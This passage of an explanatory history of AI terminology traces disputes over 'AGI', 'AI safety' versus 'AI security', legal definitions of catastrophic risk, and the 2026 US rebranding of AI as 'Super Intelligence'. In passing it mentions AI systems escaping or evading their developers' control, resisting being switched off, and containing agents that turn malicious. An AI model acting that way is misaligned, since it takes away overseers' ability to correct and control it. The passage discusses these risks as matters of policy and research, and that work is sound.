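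The arguments over whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI show how much room the term leaves for disagreement. The AGI Society compared the model with a long list of proposed tests and concluded that none is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* found that once leading models understand how a game works, they generally finish it about as efficiently as people do. But ARC Prize, which runs the test, had warned that even a near-perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI.

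Two researchers whom Musser interviewed disagreed by years about when AGI arrives. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks it arrived with the first large language models, because they could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words. Joscha Bach, who worked on AGI before the companies adopted the term, thinks a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Agüera y Arcas adds that many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence. That usage makes Brockman's claim sound much larger than it would have to Goertzel in 2002.

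### Names that were meant to be clearer

Some people have tried to avoid the term "AGI". In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who was helping to run the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote instead about "transformative AI", meaning AI that brings about a change comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. A funder that cares about consequences can use this definition without deciding what intelligence is. The definition also covers a collection of narrow systems that together transform the world, even if none of them is general. But nobody can test whether a new model meets it, because the change has to happen first.

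Dario Amodei, who led *Concrete Problems* in 2016 and now runs Anthropic, wrote in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace" that "AGI" had gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He preferred "powerful AI", by which he meant AI that would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, work through a computer on tasks lasting days or weeks, and run as millions of copies. This definition is much more specific than the Charter's, but the name conveys none of it, since most people would already call the AI of 2024 powerful.

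Others wanted to stop discussing the goal and talk about particular systems. Alexandre Lebrun, who runs AMI Labs, told reporters in July 2026 that he opposed using "AGI" in the industry, according to the Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞's *AI 術語定義掀論戰 AMI Labs 執行長籲捨「AGI」炒作* (2026). He and Yann LeCun co-founded the company, which builds "world models" that predict how physical objects behave. An unnamed researcher complained in the same article that everyone imagines something different when they hear "AGI", and that for venture capitalists it is whatever will get their company valued at $10 billion. 蕃新聞 adds that Lebrun's position may also be good marketing, since it presents AMI Labs as the company that puts science first.

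Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, made a political case against the term. They called it vague and said its definitions mostly suit the financial arrangements of whoever offers them. In their view, it lets executives promise endless abundance and avoid accountability while collecting private and public money. The Microsoft agreement is strong evidence for their claim about definitions. But a company can define a goal to suit an investor and still reach it, so the agreement does not show that machines able to do most human work are a myth.

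### One survey, two dates

Surveys of AI researchers have accidentally measured how much the wording matters. In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 replied. In 2023, they repeated the survey with researchers who had published at six venues, and 2,778 replied. Both times, they randomly gave each respondent one of two descriptions of a future with very advanced AI.

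Some respondents forecast "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could meet the same standard for every *occupation*. Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore anything that requires a human by its nature, such as serving on a jury.

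The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The table gives the year in which the average reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The date given for occupations should therefore be no later than the date given for tasks, or at least close to it. People were randomly assigned to one question or the other, so differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the seventy-year gap.

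The questions also differed in other ways. Respondents in the occupation group first gave dates for particular jobs, including truck driver and surgeon, and had to think of one that machines would be among the last to take over. Thinking about such a job probably leads people to give a later date for all jobs. Only the task group was told to assume that scientific progress would continue without major disruption. Grace and colleagues did not know which difference mattered, so the surveys show the effect of two sets of questions, not just of the words "task" and "occupation".

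A newspaper in 2023 could have reported that AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at everything by 2047 or, from the same survey, that they did not expect all jobs to be automatable until 2116. A writer who wanted more alarm could have used 2027, the date by which the task group saw a 10% chance of machines outperforming people at everything. All three reports would have been accurate. Etzioni's 2016 survey had allowed opposite headlines because he and his critics interpreted the same dates differently, whereas the later survey itself gave different dates.

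The word "every" in a definition can by itself push a forecast date back. Suppose a panel of forecasters said that AI would not beat very good professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation until 2050. That date would be correct even if AI surpassed the best programmers, lawyers and accountants much sooner, as long as one obscure profession took until 2050. Brockman could also be right under a definition that requires AI to do only "most" work, or only most of the work people do at a computer. A government that planned around either statement without checking the definition could be badly wrong about when to expect trouble, because AI does not need to master every profession to be dangerous.

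### Who the confusion has hurt

The vagueness of "AGI" has caused problems for companies mainly where someone could enforce the term. OpenAI and Microsoft needed a profit threshold, then a panel of experts, and finally a contract whose payments did not depend on AGI. Outside the contract, the vagueness has probably helped companies, because investors can hear a promise of enormous profits in "AGI" while engineers hear a scientific ambition. An executive can also announce that AGI has arrived without saying which of these has happened. In July 2026, 蕃新聞 was still reporting that Huang thought AGI was five years away, though it may have been repeating an older remark. He announced its arrival in September, and the contradiction does not seem to have harmed him.

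People who warn about AGI are in a weaker position, because if a company declares AGI and daily life goes on much as before, many listeners will conclude the warnings were wrong. The warnings were usually about a machine able to overpower its makers, whereas Brockman was talking about a product customers could use that week. Forecasters who predicted "AGI" by some year without defining it have made this worse, since critics can choose an easy definition and say the danger failed to appear, or a demanding one and say the date was foolish.

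People who warn about AI risk have also benefited from the term. Now that companies have adopted AGI as a goal, critics can no longer reply that no serious organisation is trying to build it, as they commonly did when Hassabis hesitated on stage in 2010. Nobody has measured whether this benefit outweighs the confusion the term causes. The confusion is also easier to avoid than the stigma of "singularity" was, because a warning can describe the dangerous ability directly. Hubinger's forecast that AI might kill all humans within a decade, for example, doesn't depend on what counts as AGI.

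## Why governments moved from "safety" to "security", 2023 to 2026

In November 2023, the British government hosted the AI Safety Summit, where countries discussed dangerous AI. It limited the summit mainly to "frontier AI", which it defined by comparison with existing models, and so avoided having to decide what counts as AGI. Less than two years later, Britain and the United States had both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes.

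### Bletchley Park and "frontier AI"

In *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction to the Bletchley Park summit for the public and participants, the UK government admitted that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. It suggested defining the term very broadly, as preventing and reducing any harm from AI, deliberate or accidental, to one person or to the whole world. It then chose two dangers for the summit: misuse, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack, and loss of control over advanced systems. It left misinformation, discrimination and mass automation to other international bodies.

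The UK government's *Frontier AI capabilities and risks discussion paper* (2023) defined "frontier AI" as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", which at the time were mostly the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The UK's AI Safety Summit that year also covered some narrow systems with dangerous abilities.

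*The AI Safety Summit and Frontier AI*, a commentary by the law firm Bristows, traces much of this focus to a paper published that July by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and several policy organisations. The paper defined frontier AI as highly capable models that could be dangerous enough "to pose severe risks to public safety", so applying the term required a judgment about danger. The British definition is easier to apply because it only requires a comparison with other models, but the frontier moves whenever a company releases a better one. A model that could help someone make a weapon in 2023 would have fallen behind the frontier by 2026, even though it could still help make the weapon. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends "frontier AI" for discussing the newest models but advises against concentrating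 only on them.

Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union agreed to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The declaration mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", but not extinction or existential risk. It also affirms the importance of fairness, privacy and reducing bias. Like the open letter of 2015, it was broad enough for people with very different worries to support.

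Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States announced its own within NIST, the federal agency for technical standards. The British body had previously been called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. The UK government presented *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) to Parliament. In the foreword, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, quoted I. J. Good, a former Bletchley codebreaker who originated the idea of an intelligence explosion: "It is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously."

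More than 100 organisations, including trade unions and human rights groups, had protested just before the summit. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) reports their complaint that the government had marginalised the people AI affected most. In the full letter, published by the TUC (Britain's federation of trade unions), they objected to speculation about "the remote 'existential risks' of 'frontier' AI systems". The critics were right about the government's priorities, although its introduction to the summit doesn't use the phrase "existential risks". "Frontier AI" is defined by what systems can do, so the term excludes a simple program that wrongly cuts off welfare payments, however many people it hurts.

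Others disliked the metaphor. Jacobin's *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024) argued that Americans had used the idea of an open frontier to excuse land grabs and exploitation, and that technology companies were using it to escape the law. Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) urged people to reject the term altogether. The metaphor flatters the companies by making them sound like pioneers. But at Bletchley, governments used it to single out the same companies for "a particularly strong responsibility" to make their systems safe, so it is hard to say that the term gave them licence to do as they liked.

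### The Paris summit

France called its February 2025 summit the AI Action Summit, and India called the next one, in 2026, the AI Impact Summit. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether tests can verify companies' safety claims, attributes each change to a separate cause but identifies a common movement away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. France's motive was fairly clearly to attract investment in its AI industry, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that France announced commitments of more than €109 billion.

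The US vice president, JD Vance, rejected the older name. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he told the summit, according to The Spectator's transcript, adding that this had been the conference's title a couple of years earlier. He said he was there to talk about "AI opportunity". Later he said that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

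Vance gave several reasons for this view. The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) reports that he warned too much regulation could cripple a growing industry. He also suspected, as did many of the industry's left-wing critics, that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. RedState's *Lightning in a Bottle* (2025) reproduces passages in which he promised to keep American AI free of "ideological bias" and complained that hostile governments used AI for censorship and surveillance. Near the end of the speech he conceded that safety mattered, according to All Global News' *JD Vance on AI*, but his line about hand-wringing spread much more widely.

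Sixty-one countries and regional blocs signed the summit's final statement, which still called for AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy" (DW, 2025). The United States and Britain did not sign. A British spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not deal adequately with national security.

### What the new names changed

Three days after Vance's speech, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at a security conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and promised that the institute's work "won't change". The release also said that the institute would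 "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

The two statements cannot both be quite right, because the institute's 2023 plan included tests for biased answers and discrimination. Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from misuse, so he had not abandoned the worry about losing control.

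| Work | The institute's plan in 2023 | After the change of name |
|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Included | Continued, with more emphasis |
| Loss of control | Included | Continued, though the press release does not mention it |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | No longer a focus, left to other programmes |
| Psychological harm and privacy | Included | Not mentioned in the press release or Kyle's letter |
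| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named as priorities | A new team working with the Home Office |

In July 2025 the renamed institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under human control. Most of the work relevant to extinction risk therefore survived under the new label, but the change was a loss for people worried about discrimination. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) objected instead to the partnership with the Ministry of Defence's scientists, on the grounds that AI systems were themselves too vulnerable to attack to be trusted with national security.

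The timing is only weak evidence that Britain wanted to please Washington. Kyle announced the new name along with a new team and an agreement with Anthropic, which officials had presumably prepared before Vance spoke.

In May 2024 the US Department of Commerce based the strategy of its AI Safety Institute on the principle that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He explained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He added that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", although the institute had never had the power to impose standards.

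CAISI stayed within NIST and would still test companies' models by voluntary agreement. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He also gave it openly competitive tasks, such as comparing American systems with those of rival countries and opposing "burdensome" regulation abroad. He didn't mention losing control of AI in his statement, and the word "demonstrable" makes that risk hard to include, since nobody can demonstrate a takeover before it happens.

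MacKenzie, writing for an advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name". Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, saw a shift from long-term risk and public accountability to speed and global competition. MacKenzie was right that the tests for weapons and cyberattacks continued, but Carvao was right about nearly everything else. MacKenzie's group also had a good reason to stress continuity, because describing the institute as defeated would have made it harder to defend.

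### Safety, "wokeness" and censorship

Krueger, a former research director at the British institute, thinks people confused "AI safety" with "wokeness", a mostly hostile name for progressive views on race and gender. He accuses the Trump administration and technology companies of using this confusion to dismiss common worries about unemployment, killer robots and extinction. He says this was easy because developers' early safety work on language models had made reducing racial and gender bias a major goal. He is unsure how well the tactic worked but believes it led some people to rename their work "AI security".

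The official statements partly support him. Vance, Lutnick and Kyle all brought up bias, censorship or free speech when explaining the move away from safety. This doesn't show that they meant to mislead anyone, and the administration had a reasonable point about chatbots. When a company trains a model to be "harmless", someone has to decide which answers are harmful, and a conservative may fairly ask who decides. Kirk and colleagues had raised a similar question about "alignment" in 2023. But the objection doesn't address whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent, or whether it would resist being switched off.

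This stigma was possible because "AI safety" had broadened to cover both offensive answers and human extinction. People who opposed work on offensive answers could therefore reject the whole field by name. Ethics researchers had complained for years that safety researchers neglected bias, and the Bletchley summit had deliberately left it out. Fifteen months after the summit, two governments were distancing themselves from "safety" partly because people associated the word with bias.

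### What "AI security" means

Engineers usually distinguish safety (protection from accidents) from security (protection from people who intend harm). *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) points out that Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both, and cites the British renaming as an example of what the single word hides.

Even in English, the boundary between safety and security had already blurred. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) notes that *Concrete Problems* treated security as a separate but closely related field, while the 2025 International AI Safety Report counted malicious use as a safety risk. An AI system that escapes its developers' control is hard to classify as either a safety or a security problem. It looks like an accident because no outsider has attacked the system, but the system may behave like an intruder.

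*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) set out an agenda for the field based on the views of more than 20 experts. It found that "AI security" could refer to the effects of advanced AI on national security or to the protection of AI systems from cyberattack. A decade earlier, the term had mostly meant research on inputs that trick a program into misclassifying an image. The paper adopted a definition centred on cybersecurity that includes guarding a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) against theft and containing AI agents that may turn malicious.

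Under this definition, much of the British institute's work is not AI security. Testing whether a model can help someone design a biological weapon concerns national security, which Gekker and colleagues mostly set aside. But they include an AI that attacks the computers it runs on, one of the oldest fears in AI safety. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the agenda, is from Redwood Research, a group known for work on controlling AI that may have bad goals. The term "security" had given such researchers a way to discuss the danger with intelligence officials and cybersecurity firms.

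The experts ranked clearer terminology as the ninth most cost-effective improvement. Gekker and colleagues proposed a shared glossary and surveys of how people use the terms, but warned against standardising too early, because some disputes over words reflect real disagreements. Several of them work for companies that sell AI security services, and they disclose that their recommendations could bring those companies business.

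### Definitions in law

A minister can use "safety" or "security" without choosing among these meanings, but a legislature that wants to fine a company cannot. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, uses the term "catastrophic risk". It means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

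- **Help with weapons.** It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- **Act criminally without supervision.** It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- **Escape control.** It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law also defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold that stays fixed as other companies build new models. The threshold is easy to check, but it can miss a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

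With these definitions, a court can decide whether a company had to report a danger without deciding what "AI safety" means. A judge would still have to interpret "foreseeable" and "material", but would not have to settle whether extinction matters more than discrimination, because legislators had already chosen which harms the definitions cover. Neither a model that contributes to 40 deaths in one incident nor a chatbot that drives 60 people to suicide one at a time meets the threshold for injuries, though both are unsafe in the ordinary sense.

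Other legislators used different terms and definitions. The version of New York's RAISE Act that passed the legislature in June 2025 used "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk", which covers large-scale effects on public health, safety, security and fundamental rights. Unlike California's definition, this one can include discrimination. American legislators had not settled on a name for the institute either. In June 2026, a draft from the House Science Committee (2026) proposed establishing a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST.

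### "Safety" returns to the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which used the president's preferred name for all AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) gives the text another title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which kept the language of Bletchley. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the commitments legally binding.

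The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists SpaceX in place of xAI. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reported that each company had until the end of the month to form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Missing the deadline carried no penalty. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported further dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

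Less than two years after Vance's speech, his administration was asking companies for safety teams. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chaired the task force, so a security official was supervising work that the government again called safety. The most likely reason for this change is that AI models had broken into other organisations' computers that summer. Officials needed something from the companies, and "safety" was still the ordinary word for it.

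Calling a company "unsafe" also remained a serious accusation. On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", because it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists. Tegmark signed, and so did Pinker, who had mocked fears of an AI takeover a decade earlier. The signatures do not show agreement about the danger, because someone who thinks such fears are foolish can still object to a company that spreads them while building the technology. But the charge could embarrass Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, only because customers and investors still cared whether an AI company was safe.

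## "Superintelligence" as a brand, a target for a ban and an official name for AI, 2023 to 2026

In Bostrom's 2014 book, "superintelligence" meant an intellect far beyond any human's, and no such intellect existed. Companies later turned the word into a brand, and campaigners asked governments to ban the technology it described. The White House accord of September 2026 then used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI of every kind.

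### How companies took up the word

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, one of the company's founders. OpenAI gave the team four years to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far. Leike and Sutskever said they wrote about superintelligence instead of AGI "to stress a much higher capability level", and warned that superintelligence could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". Bostrom had used the word in the same sense and had the same worry.

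The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team, and former insiders told Fortune that it had never received the promised computing power. In June Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence Inc., which advertised "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The word "safe" in the company's name still implied that superintelligence could be dangerous. The name also suggested to investors an extremely valuable product, and by April 2025 they reportedly valued the company at $32 billion, although it had nothing to sell.

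Meta used the word more optimistically. In June 2025 Mark Zuckerberg put the company's AI teams, including those working on existing products, into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. A month later he published a letter promising everyone a "personal superintelligence" that would help them reach their goals and "be a better friend to those you care about". The letter briefly mentions "novel safety concerns", but a reader who met the word there would have pictured a very good assistant, probably built into glasses, rather than a machine that might take control of the world from the people who made it.

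Altman also called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company" that June. The companies probably changed terms for commercial reasons, since several were already promising AGI and anyone who wanted to promise more needed a bigger word. Meta's use diluted the term, because engineers improving a chatbot's answers could now officially be working on superintelligence.

The older meaning never quite disappeared inside these companies. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes a recent warning by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, against a "handover" of society to AI. Wang found it hard to imagine people keeping control of "superintelligence that is 1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

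### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement's introduction described superintelligence as AI that could "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks".

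Unlike the institute's pause letter of 2023, the new statement had no end date, and it demanded much more than the one-sentence statement on extinction. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon. More than 100,000 people eventually added their names, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not.

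The statement's focus on superintelligence helps to explain why such different people signed it. Its first sentence praised AI tools for the health and prosperity they might bring, so people who liked or sold chatbots could still sign. Bannon and Rice disagree on most issues, but neither had to take a position on bias, censorship or the price of electricity. The companies had also made the demand easier to defend. In 2014 a critic could have replied that nobody was trying to build a superintelligence, but by 2025 one of the world's largest companies had a division named after it.

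A poll of 2,000 American adults, which the institute released with the statement, found that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development. The 64% is less impressive than it looks, because it combines people who wanted a permanent ban with people who wanted proof of safety first, a condition few would reject for any dangerous product. The institute also had an interest in the result. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the demand was not fringe, even if the poll was well off.

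The statement did not explain how to recognise a superintelligence before it was finished. Companies do not know in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, so a prohibition would have to stop them at an earlier, more measurable point. A later bill in Congress had to specify that point.

### From "pure genius" to an executive order

Trump objected to the word "artificial". Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the objection to July 2025, when the president launched his administration's AI plan. "I don't even like the name," Trump said, adding that AI was "not artificial, it's genius" and that he was serious about changing the name. That December he tried out "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws.

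On 19 September 2026 Trump polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network. Hendrix lists the options as "Superior Intelligence", "Extreme Intelligence" and "Supreme Intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a vote held after Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September. That vote had only two options, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. The simplest explanation for the difference is that Trump held two polls. Voters in the second could not choose to keep the old name.

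In the UN speech, Trump announced that all American documents, "and hopefully the world's", would now call AI "Super Intelligence". "Let's see if I have any power," he added. A State Department official told diplomats to replace the old term in their documents and positions, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, used the new one at the UN the next day.

Trump signed the executive order "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence" on 29 September. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Where the rule applies, they "will not acknowledge" the terms "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Older regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and no agency may override a statute that uses the old term.

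### Everything the law calls AI

The order defines Super Intelligence as whatever an existing law, section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, defines as artificial intelligence, and it sets no standard that a machine has to meet. The existing definition covers any machine-based system that can, for goals that people have set, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Spam filters and programs that suggest what to watch next both qualify. The law firm Wiley says in its summary, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, that the order changes the terminology but not the range of technologies that federal law covers.

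This was meant to be provisional. The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence, including any changes to the legal definition of AI. Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) put the deadline at 28 November. No proposal seems to have become public by 6 December, when Giella was still giving the borrowed definition. Kratsios may have delivered one privately, since the order only calls for him to send it to the president.

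If Kratsios's proposal kept the broad definition, a spam filter would legally be a super intelligence. If it used a narrow one, such as AI that exceeds human ability in most fields, agencies would need another word for nearly everything they use, and the obvious choice is "AI", the term they have just given up. Wiley's lawyers saw a further problem for companies, because technical standards, compliance programmes and state laws all use the term "AI".

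### The case for the new name

Trump's main argument is that "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The word does suggest that in "artificial flowers" and "artificial smile", but it can also mean that people made something, as with an artificial hip, which bears real weight. The second meaning is the historically relevant one, because the computer scientist John McCarthy used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop whose members hoped to make machines think.

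The order argues that today's most advanced systems far exceed what people imagined when they coined the old term, and do more than imitate parts of human intelligence. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) makes a similar argument, which Stanciuc paraphrases as a complaint that the old name implies the tools merely copy human thinking. The description of the most advanced systems is fair, but it gives no reason to rename simpler ones such as spam filters. It is also a weak argument against "artificial", because the word describes how an intelligence came about, not how clever it is, and would still apply to a machine that surpassed everyone alive.

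Journalists have suggested another motive for the new label. By the autumn of 2026, many Americans disliked AI and the data centres that run it. *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (Lawler, 2026) describes the label as part of a wider effort to change how the public sees AI. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had started to call data centres "super intelligence factories".

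Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, called Trump's new name for AI, "super intelligence", "a poor choice of new brand" in eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), an AFP story. He reasoned that if "artificial" already frightens people, "super" ought to frighten them more. Ronald Kline, a historian at Cornell University, said in the same story that the new phrase implies going beyond human intelligence, not just simulating it. The name may be even more alarming to people who have read Yudkowsky and Soares's recent book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026) notes that the word evokes doomsday for Yudkowsky and Soares's school of thought. Trump himself seemed to notice the problem, saying on 4 December that the technology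 might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that".

Litt (2026), in *Why Trump’s Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, objected that the language around AI already puts too much emphasis on intelligence and too little on artifice. Litt thought the name would make people too impressed by the machines, while another critic thought it would make people too frightened of them. Both could be right about different listeners. Nobody appears to have tested either claim, although the method that Langer and colleagues used for "algorithm" and "robot" would suit the question well.

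In the week of the order, YouGov asked which term was better for the technology. Of those who responded, 53% chose "artificial intelligence" and 9% chose "super intelligence". The poll is a much better guide to public opinion than 50,000 votes from the president's own followers, but it was taken early. People usually prefer a name they know, and Americans had known "artificial intelligence" for decades and the new name for a week. The poll also doesn't show whether the new name makes anyone like AI more or fear it less.

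The term "artificial intelligence" has been disliked before and stayed in use. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1969 that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

### Who says "SI"

Several executives adopted the term quickly. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceXAI, the AI unit of SpaceX, as SpaceXSI. Zuckerberg, whose AI division already had the word in its name, used "super intelligence" on a call with investors. Huang defended the term in a television interview. When he said "AI" at the White House, he corrected himself and promised, "I am going to get good at this".

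In private, the companies were less committed to the term. Some representatives told Lawler they would use "SI" with the president and the federal government, and others did not expect it to spread further. A Washington lobbyist told AFP that the choice of term "isn't a fight you need to pick".

On 8 October Trump wrote that the White House would consider anyone who refused the term an "ENEMY", without explaining what would happen to them. On 27 October he attacked The Wall Street Journal for not using it. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence" Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026) reported concern that the name had become a political loyalty test. If so, an executive who says "SI" reveals something about the company's relations with the president, but very little about whether the company considers its machines superintelligent.

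Within a day, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", "notwithstanding any rebranded or different terminology used by the federal government". His office's announcement, *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), described the order as "declaring the obvious". Newsom had a practical reason as well as a political one to keep the existing term, because the state's law on catastrophic risk, which he had signed a year earlier, depends on its definitions.

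Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, wanted to keep the new term for a narrower use. In a post on 1 December, he guaranteed that from the next year Congress would not call AI "SI", except for the most advanced language models, those at or near "the high bar of super intelligence". This is closer to Bostrom's meaning than anything in the executive order, though a model could be near the bar without passing it. New bills on advanced AI still used the old name that week. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported on one, the SAFE AI Act, in the same issue as the deadlines set by the White House's "SI Force".

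Federal agencies mostly complied but did not do so consistently:

- **State Department.** In October an internal cable extended the new term to emails, speeches and official titles but preserved legal language and historical records, as DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, reported. In December its page on an international supply-chain agreement still used "Super Intelligence" at the top and "AI" four times further down.
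- **Energy Department.** It announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science". Half of the twelve projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names.
- **Immigration and Customs Enforcement.** It asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres.
- **Federal Trade Commission.** It wrote "superintelligence" as one word, which is how Bostrom and the AI companies spell it.
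- **National Institutes of Health.** It put up a banner warning visitors that they might see both terms.

Some of this is because changing so many web pages takes time. The order set no deadline for agencies, so those with old pages were not defying it. Three days after Trump signed it, the White House's own website still had the heading "Lead the World in AI".

The new term could also cause confusion. On 13 November, with every flight in the country grounded, a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether the failure might be related to AI. "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Mullin replied, then said he could not rule anything out. Hendrix thought Mullin was almost joking. But someone who heard only that the government could not rule out Super Intelligence as the reason the planes had stopped could reasonably have worried.

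### What a ban on superintelligence would now ban

The day after Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to permanently ban artificial superintelligence. They had announced the bill earlier that month, before Trump settled on "super", and Trump had been complaining about the word "artificial" for over a year, so the overlap in wording was probably a coincidence.

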